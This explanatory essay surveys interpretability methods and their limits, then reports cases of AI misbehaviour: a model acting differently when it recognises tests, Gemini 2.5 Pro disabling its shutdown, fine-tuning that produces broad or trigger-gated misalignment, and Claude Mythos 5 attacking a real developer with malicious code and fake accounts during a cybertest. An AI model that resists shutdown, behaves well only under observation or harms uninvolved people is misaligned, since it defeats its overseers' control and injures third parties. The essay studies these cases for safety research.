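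An explanation that includes only the components that measurably change the output leaves out how those components became active. Mueller illustrates this with a circuit for continuing numbered lists that Marks and colleagues had found in Pythia 70M, a small model. The circuit included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but showed no causes of that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis to explain that feature's activation, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. A graph of every such local cause would be too large to read, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

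### When the output is a random draw

An attribution graph explains the scores a model assigns to tokens, but not the random draw that picks one of them. For example, it can show why "oak" was more probable than "maple", but not why a particular run ended in "maple".

Randomness also makes it less clear what a model would have said in response to a different prompt. The simplest approach is to run the model on the other prompt and treat the resulting probabilities as the answer. Two other research groups developed a method that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Changing the prompt while keeping the same random numbers then shows what the same run would have produced.

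Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), defends the simpler approach and shows that the two approaches can give different results. Suppose that a model gives each of 1,000 answers the same probability for either of two prompts, and that it has just given answer number 1 to the first prompt. With the random numbers fixed, it would certainly have given the same answer to the second. On the simpler approach, the probability of that answer is 1 in 1,000.

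The methods can also differ when the original answer is no longer possible. In another of Beckers's examples, where the answers are trees, a model outputs "oak" but would have had no chance of doing so with another prompt.

| Answer | Probability on the actual prompt | Probability on the other prompt | Probability with the randomness held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Maple | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
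| Ash | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The last column averages over all the random numbers that could have led to "oak". Beckers objects that the column's shift from maple to ash comes from the choice of sampling method and that nothing in the observed answer justifies it.

Beckers treats each token as a truly random draw. One could instead follow the actual program, in which the random numbers might depend on the time of day, but then the answer to "what would it have said?" might depend on whether we also imagine asking on Wednesday rather than Tuesday. Beckers rejects this option because he considers such details irrelevant to what people mean by a language model.

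Most explanations concern what the model tends to do, so it seems right to let the sampling randomness vary for these. Keeping it fixed is still useful in some cases, such as comparing models more efficiently. Beckers's results cover only changes to the prompt, but interventions on activations raise a similar choice. Most interpretability experiments report how an intervention changes the probabilities, which avoids having to say what one particular draw would have been.

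### One prompt at a time

Attention patterns and error terms differ from prompt to prompt, so each attribution graph describes the model only near one input. Explaining a longer answer requires a separate graph for every token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) covers slightly more of the output by tracing selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and building a graph for each sentence.

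Lewis's account of explanation suggests a way to go further, by looking for what the histories of similar outputs have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", looked for a feature that was active on all of them, and found none. Features were also more specific in larger transcoders.

The histories may still have something in common at a coarser grain. A researcher could group all the features that promote "during" and find that at least one is active every time. But if membership requires only that a feature promotes "during", this finding shows little more than that the model tends to produce the word. The group would explain more if its members also had similar causes, or if intervening on it had consistent effects on new prompts.

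### Connections across prompts

Some connections between features do not depend on the prompt. One feature writes to the residual stream along one direction, another reads from it along its own direction, and the overlap between the two determines the connection's strength, called a virtual weight. Virtual weights between addition features form a clear pattern, in which features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This pattern helps explain a whole class of sums.

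Elsewhere, virtual weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many have strong connections by accident, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the virtual weight V by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × E[a(s) × a(t)] / E[a(t)]

E is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with cases counted more heavily when the target is strongly active. If V is 10 but the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is 0. If V is 0.5 and the fraction is 4, the adjusted weight is 2.

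The adjustment removes many accidental connections, but it can give a high rank to a pair of features with almost no direct connection, simply because they often occur together. It also hides inhibition, since two features are never active together if one always switches the other off. It doesn't cover effects that pass through attention. The result depends on both the network's weights and the texts that researchers used for the averages, so it could change with different texts.

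Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) tests whether the adjusted weights help identify causes. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to represent green were active. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature's strongest downstream connections were to features for colour codes in computer programs. When the researchers asked for the colour code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

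For a broader test, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the right one's rank as (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1). A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
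|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections helped more than the list of promoted tokens, but ten groups are a small sample, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. The improvement is also modest. In a group of four, a score of 0.457 would put the right feature at an average position of about 2.4, and 0.355 at about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing.

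## Neurons, features, directions and text: what the other methods explain

An attribution graph describes how a model handled one prompt. Most other interpretability methods describe something that recurs across prompts, such as a neuron, a learned feature or a direction in the residual stream. Their descriptions apply more widely, but depend more on choosing the right unit. If a neuron did something different on every prompt, a description of it would explain very little. In late 2026, researchers argued publicly over whether neurons are as inconsistent as much of the field had assumed.

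### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

The neurons in this dispute belong to the feedforward parts of transformers. In many recent models, each neuron has two lists of input weights, g and u, and one list of output weights, w. If x is the residual stream at some token, after rescaling, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost 0, so the first factor acts as a gate. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream. Since w is fixed after training, the neuron can only push the stream in the direction of w, when a is positive, or in the opposite direction, when a is negative. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's poles.

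One can describe a neuron by the texts that activate it or by its effect on the model's output, and the two descriptions can differ. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B of a neuron that raises the score of "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if one looks only at its inputs, although it has the same effect on the output in both cases. That effect matters for explaining why the model said "John", while the inputs matter for explaining why the neuron was active.

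### Sparse autoencoder features

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a well-known one, in an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

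A plane has only two perpendicular directions, but a network could fit three features, A, B and C, into it at angles of 120°. Measuring an activation along A's direction gives 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is. A later neuron that ignores negative values can therefore detect A. But if A and B are both present, the measurement drops to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so superposition works best when few features are present at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, and they interfere with one another much less.

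Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover these directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is its strength on this input, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and having many features active at once. A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas the cross-layer transcoders used to build attribution graphs imitate a computation. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest, and can test that interpretation by adding or removing the feature's direction.

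This method can reveal things researchers weren't looking for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that found, by chance, features that were active only for people and things the model knew facts about. Adding or removing these features could make the model invent facts instead of saying it didn't know, or decline to answer simple questions.

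But the approximation leaves out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with a leading autoencoder's reconstructions usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders have changed since then, but at the end of 2025 Nanda and colleagues still saw no sign that the error was going away.

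### Probes and steering directions

Researchers who already know which property interests them don't need a full list of features. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, on activations from labelled examples. A typical probe calculates

probability = σ(v · h + c)

where v is a learned direction, c is a constant and σ turns any number into a probability. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called probes a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. As with the letters recovered from ripples in a pond, the information that a probe finds may have no effect on what happens next.

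Steering does test for an effect. Researchers run the model on two contrasting prompts, or two sets of them, subtract one average activation from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream on new prompts. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic used this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests and was unusually good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, derived from a single pair of prompts, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction.

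The experiment partly explains why the model behaved well in every test rather than misbehaving in some. The explanation is coarse because it relies on one disposition of the whole model to cover many tests, without tracing the model's computation in any of them. It is also less certain than it appears from the numbers. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, a behaviour the tests looked for. The direction that did change the model's behaviour may therefore have altered something besides its recognition of tests.

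Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. They compare interventions on networks with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing, but finches with permanent damage to the same region soon sing again. The sudden change disrupts other regions that receive signals from it, so the immediate loss of song is a poor guide to what the silenced region itself does. Switching off part of a network can instead make that part seem less important than it is, because later components sometimes compensate for it.

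### The Jacobian lens

A lens translates an activation into words without labelled examples. The oldest version, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the last layer's output into token scores. This ignores the effect of the remaining layers. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, accounts for their average effect.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. If raising one number in an activation by 0.01 raises the score of "Texas" by 0.03, the slope is 3. The slopes vary with the text because later layers respond differently to different inputs. Researchers therefore average the Jacobians from many token positions to get one matrix for each layer. Multiplying a new activation by this matrix estimates which words the activation generally makes more likely.

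Averaging widens the lens's scope but makes it less accurate on particular prompts. If the slope for "Texas" were 3 in half of all texts and −1 in the other half, the average would be 1, which is wrong for every text. According to Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, some positions also contribute slopes so noisy that they corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor results. In Anthropic's preliminary tests, the new lens revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

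The slopes describe what would happen after small changes, so the lens contains more causal information than a probe does. However, applying the lens to a new activation only reads that activation, without intervening on it.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

A lens produces a list of words and an autoencoder produces a list of features, but someone still has to interpret them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained language models to write the interpretation.

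A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

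‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

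If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0. Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of the text before each activation. This gave a score of about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

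The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so in principle the two parts could develop a private code. The initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting away from ordinary wording keep the descriptions readable, but don't guarantee that they are accurate. For example, when a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king whom the text does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such mistakes are usually close to the topic, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

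We can check claims about the input by reading it, but not claims about what the model is representing. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. It calls the description implausible rather than false, because a model could conceivably represent something about dogs while processing the recipe.

Researchers can test a description causally by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". In one description, the researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse and changed related words such as "carrots". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. With strong enough steering,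 "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent, so the description had identified something that influenced the rhyme, but probably not the whole plan.

The method has also helped to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. The descriptions did not mention the training data, but they helped the researchers narrow their search. The researchers then looked beyond the descriptions and traced the behaviour to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but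 left the responses in their original languages.

Each description covers one activation, so it does not show how the model got from one layer to the next. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes a variant that would describe the computation between two layers.

### Which question each method can answer

| Method | Unit | Scope | Reads or intervenes | Question it can help answer |
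|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | One unit of a feedforward layer | Many inputs to one model | Both | What activates this unit, and what does it add? |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features, few of them active at once | Many inputs, usually at one layer | Reads; adding or removing a feature intervenes | What might the model represent that nobody thought to look for? |
| Probe | A direction fitted to labelled examples | Inputs similar to the examples | Reads | Does the activation contain information about a chosen property? |
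| Steering | A direction taken from contrasting prompts | Any prompts that researchers test | Intervenes | Does behaviour change when this direction changes? |
| Jacobian lens | A whole activation, translated into tokens | All inputs, with one map per layer | Reads | Which words does this activation generally make more likely? |
| Natural language autoencoder | A whole activation, described in text | One token and layer at a time | Reads; editing the text intervenes | What might the model be representing at this point? |
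| Attribution graph | Features and their connections | One prompt | Estimates effects, which interventions then test | By what steps did the prompt lead to this token? |

A unit that recurs across prompts could supply the shared element that Lewis's account of explanation requires. Suppose a direction for "the most typical member of a category" were active however someone worded a request for a tree, and removing it made the model's answers vary. That would help explain why the model keeps answering "oak". Finding the direction active would not be enough on its own, because all requests for a tree have many other things in common. Successfully removing it on one prompt would not be enough either, because the pattern covers many prompts.

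### The dispute over neurons

The case for replacing neurons with learned features depended heavily on examples such as a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread these examples, and that this neuron responds to a V shape common to both. AISafety.info had given the accepted view, that as far as anyone could tell the two shared no underlying feature.

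Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think training had combined unrelated things at random.

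He also retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had coarser neurons. A smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. The granularity of a network's neurons can therefore depend on the network's size.

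For language models, Cammarata's evidence is less complete. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and how far one looks into weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether this is one job or several depends partly on how finely one divides jobs, and he thinks this question matters less than why these things share a neuron.

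Other researchers had already returned to neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feedforward neurons gave as sparse a description as features from sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits using neurons directly (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reported Goodfire's more detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feedforward blocks, or experts, for each token.

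Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts on every run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues then traced which neurons drove each neuron and which used its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off.

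These results are good evidence that many neurons have describable roles, though two of the tests are easier than they may appear. Random text seldom resembles the passages that activate a neuron, so similar passages that don't activate it would have been a harder comparison. A small rise in loss can also hide a large drop in ability, as Bushnaq complained about how researchers reported on sparse autoencoders. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

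Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so many neurons could still contribute two unrelated concepts at different times. For example, a neuron might add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

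*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons as steering directions worked about as well as using trained methods.

### What legible neurons would leave unexplained

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article drawing on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports two early objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic view of the field, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading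 models work. Potts's objection came before Goodfire published its measurements, which address part of it. Hilton's figure is hard to compare with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how those neurons combine to produce an answer.

Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had given their reasons for doubt ten months before the essay. One was superposition, which Cammarata disputes. Others would remain even if every neuron could be understood. Networks partly compensate for an intervention, so experiments on single components give unclear results. Important behaviours also increasingly develop over long stretches of written reasoning and tool use, which a description of a single computation can't cover.

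The number of neurons involved is another difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many per token because it had so many more in total. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. A complete neuron-level explanation might therefore be too long for anyone to follow, even if its parts are understandable.

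Evidence against superposition would not be enough to show that neurons are the right unit. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes, as distributed alignment search does, would separate the features.

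The answer may also differ from one part of a network to another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in feedforward neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that using superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, neurons could be good units for describing feedforward layers, and learned features could still be useful for describing the residual stream.

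### The unit as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis about the behaviour in question, rather than fixing it in advance. Researchers would first state what they want to explain, then test whether the next larger or smaller unit explains it better. For example, they can check whether the rest of the population still carries the information without a neuron that seems responsible, or whether a few neurons would be enough when a pattern across a population seems responsible.

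Brain research shows why both checks matter. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still read information about a task from the population after excluding every neuron that individually responded to that information. In image networks, by contrast, researchers have found single units that correspond to recognisable things, and manipulating them changes the network's behaviour.

Sometimes the right unit of explanation is a relation between parts. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but the pattern did not recover when they silenced both. Studying either side alone would not have shown that each can restore the other.

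The way researchers look for units can also affect which ones they find. Hu and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features varied between independently trained sparse autoencoders, but the subspaces they spanned were reproducible. For example, one autoencoder might learn directions at 0° and 90° in a plane, and another might learn directions at 30° and 120°. The two pairs share no direction, but either can describe every point in the plane. Information about a subject may then reliably lie in that plane even if "the feature for this subject" is partly an accident of the autoencoder's training. Researchers could test this by comparing the effect of changing one direction with that of changing the whole plane.

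Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model and do not depend on a second network. But they differ between separately trained models, so explaining why models agree will probably require something coarser. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed.

Testing units in this way assumes that researchers can tell where one unit ends and another begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that drawing these boundaries is the hardest part of the problem for circuits, and that theories of how training selects circuits have treated it as a detail.

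### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Nanda and colleagues had found progress towards that goal disappointing, including their own. For instance, they had expected probes built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly did not. They concluded that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unexpected things, but that someone with a specific question does better to collect relevant examples.

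The researchers now judge methods by whether they solve specific problems, and try the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown, even when told to allow it. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

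Without examining any activations, researchers explained why the model resisted shutdown rather than complying. They attributed the resistance to conflicting instructions and how the model understood them. An intervention on the prompt supports this explanation and makes a drive for self-preservation less likely. How the network weighs one instruction against another remains unknown, but fixing the problem didn't require knowing that. Nanda and colleagues no longer consider methods that look inside a model inherently more rigorous than methods that don't, though they still regard complete reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might succeed.

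Anthropic's team gave different reasons when it changed its priorities a year later. According to Lindsey, it has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating activations into text is proving manageable. The team also expects to need internal methods more than before, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

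The investigations that Anthropic now carries out after a model misbehaves often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which features of the situation influenced it. A list of active neurons would be too fine-grained to answer either question directly, so the team's interest in other levels of abstraction suits this work. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

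## Recurring behaviour within one model

After a model misbehaves, its developers want to know why it did so and whether it will do so again. Tracing the causes of the output helps explain why it happened. To predict whether it will happen again, developers also need to know which of those causes recur in other cases and whether the behaviour would stop without them. Interpretability researchers first looked for recurring causes in much simpler tasks.

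### One circuit for many prompts

The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to stop later heads, called name movers, from attending to "John", and the name movers then copy the remaining name. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

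Wang and colleagues filled sentence templates with different names, places and objects, and averaged their measurements over the resulting prompts. They mainly measured the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one. To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of heads outside it with averages over similar sentences in which no name was repeated. Those heads could no longer convey which name occurred twice, but they still carried whatever such sentences have in common. The average score difference was 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 with only the circuit intact, so the circuit preserved 87% of the difference.

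Averaging does some of what Lewis's account requires, because it picks out causes that many histories share. A head that matters only when the sentence mentions a necklace adds little to the average, so averaging excludes it. The comparison sentences determine the contrast, as in activation patching, and here the contrast is between "Mary" and "John".

An average can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the full model's difference is 4 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest, while the circuit's is 2 on the first half and 4 on the second. Both average 3, so the circuit scores 100% although it is wrong on every prompt. Comparing the circuit with the full model on each prompt would reveal the errors. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that small changes in how researchers disable the rest of the network can also greatly change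 a circuit's score.

Wang and colleagues also found backup heads. When they switched off all the name movers at once, the average difference fell by only about 5%, because these other heads took over.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) tried prompts that repeat both names. The rule "copy the name that occurs only once" gives no answer on these prompts, yet the circuit still favoured the right name, using all the same components and some additional connections. The list of heads therefore applied to more prompts than the rule researchers had inferred from it.

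### The same algorithm in different heads

A model's algorithm for a task can stay the same during training while the components that carry it out change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights through 300 billion tokens of training. The researchers searched for the circuits behind four simple tasks, including the one with repeated names, at many points in training. Models of different sizes developed the abilities, and the types of head behind them, after similar amounts of training. Individual heads later lost their roles and others took over, but the overall algorithm remained. The number of components in a circuit also fluctuated considerably.

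The particular attention heads help explain why a Pythia model answered "Mary" at one point in training, but they can't explain why it kept giving such answers after some of those heads stopped contributing. For a given algorithm, it seems to make little difference which heads carry it out, which is roughly what Woodward means by conditional irrelevance. The evidence is limited because the Pythia models have similar architectures and learned from the same text.

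An explanation can also carry over to a new task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the repeated-name circuit in a larger version of GPT-2. About 78% of its heads also belonged to the circuit for naming the colour of an object in a list. The model named the colour correctly only 49.6% of the time, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers adjusted four heads to make the second circuit behave more like the first. This successful repair supports the explanation more strongly than the overlap alone.

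A circuit can also appear to change when only the sample of prompts has changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux and colleagues repeated a popular method for finding circuits with new samples, reworded prompts and different settings. The resulting circuits varied considerably, although the network was the same. For example, if searches on two different samples each find 20 connections but share only 10, half of the connections in each circuit depend on the sample, and a single search would not reveal this.

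### Emergent misalignment

Circuits for tasks like these explain narrow abilities, but in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described a tendency that covers many unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained an undisclosed security flaw. They asked the resulting model general questions, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Some of the misaligned answers recommended something dangerous or said that AI should enslave humans. The fine-tuned model's rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions that they had chosen in advance. A later version, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported rates of up to 50% in some models.

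Learning to write flawed code was not enough to cause the misalignment. When the requests gave a computer security class as the reason for the code, fine-tuning on the same answers produced almost no misalignment. In another experiment, the training examples contained flaws only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model was misaligned when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise.

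A trace of one answer, in which the model suggested that a bored user try old medicines, might include features for boredom and medicine, but it would not show that the same change in the weights also led to the answers about enslaving humans. Most of the model's answers were still harmless, so an explanation has to account for why harmful ones became more likely on many subjects at once.

One explanation is that fine-tuning activates a shared direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice and subtracted its average activation during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Removing the resulting direction greatly reduced misalignment, even in versions of the model fine-tuned on other data. All these versions started from the same model, so the result does not show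 that unrelated models share a direction.

OpenAI researchers proposed a more specific explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after fine-tuning. The most important one was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. On this view, the flawed code made the model more likely to respond as a character who gives bad advice.

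| Intervention | Result | Expected from a shared direction? | Expected from a persona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction from a model fine-tuned on other bad examples | Much less misalignment | Yes | Yes, if the direction represents the persona |
| Strengthen the persona feature in the original model | Misaligned answers | Yes, if the feature lies near the direction | Yes |
| Give an innocent reason for the flawed code in the training examples | Almost no misalignment | No clear prediction | Yes, since a helpful teacher might write such code |
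| Fine-tune a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples | Alignment largely returns | No clear prediction | Yes, if the examples suggest a different character |

The persona account explains more of these results, but Betley and colleagues had already reported the effect of an innocent reason, so that result was not a new prediction. The steering experiments also cannot show that the feature represents a character, because a feature for malicious text in general might have the same effects. Better evidence is that a reasoning model OpenAI fine-tuned on bad examples sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

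The two accounts are compatible, since the direction could be how the network represents the persona, but neither covers every difference that matters. In one of Soligo and colleagues' models, fine-tuning changed the network only through nine small additions to its weights. Six contributed to misalignment in general, but two mainly affected medical answers. "It adopted a bad persona" would be too coarse an explanation for someone who wanted to know why the medical advice was especially poor.

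In 2026, Soligo and colleagues asked why the model became misaligned in general rather than learning only to give bad advice on one subject. For *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, they penalised changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects, and the resulting model gave bad advice only on the one subject. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted towards general misalignment. The generally misaligned model also fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one. These results help explain why the misalignment was broad, which neither the direction nor the persona feature explains by itself.

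### An incident and a tendency

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could break into simulated computer networks, and had deliberately allowed internet access. During one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the developer's GitHub project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

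In AISI's record of the model's actions and written reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas". It may have attacked them because it believed they were simulated, but AISI could not tell from one record what it would have done without that belief. A week after the incident, AISI was still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

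Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model then continues from the summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the developer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the attack.

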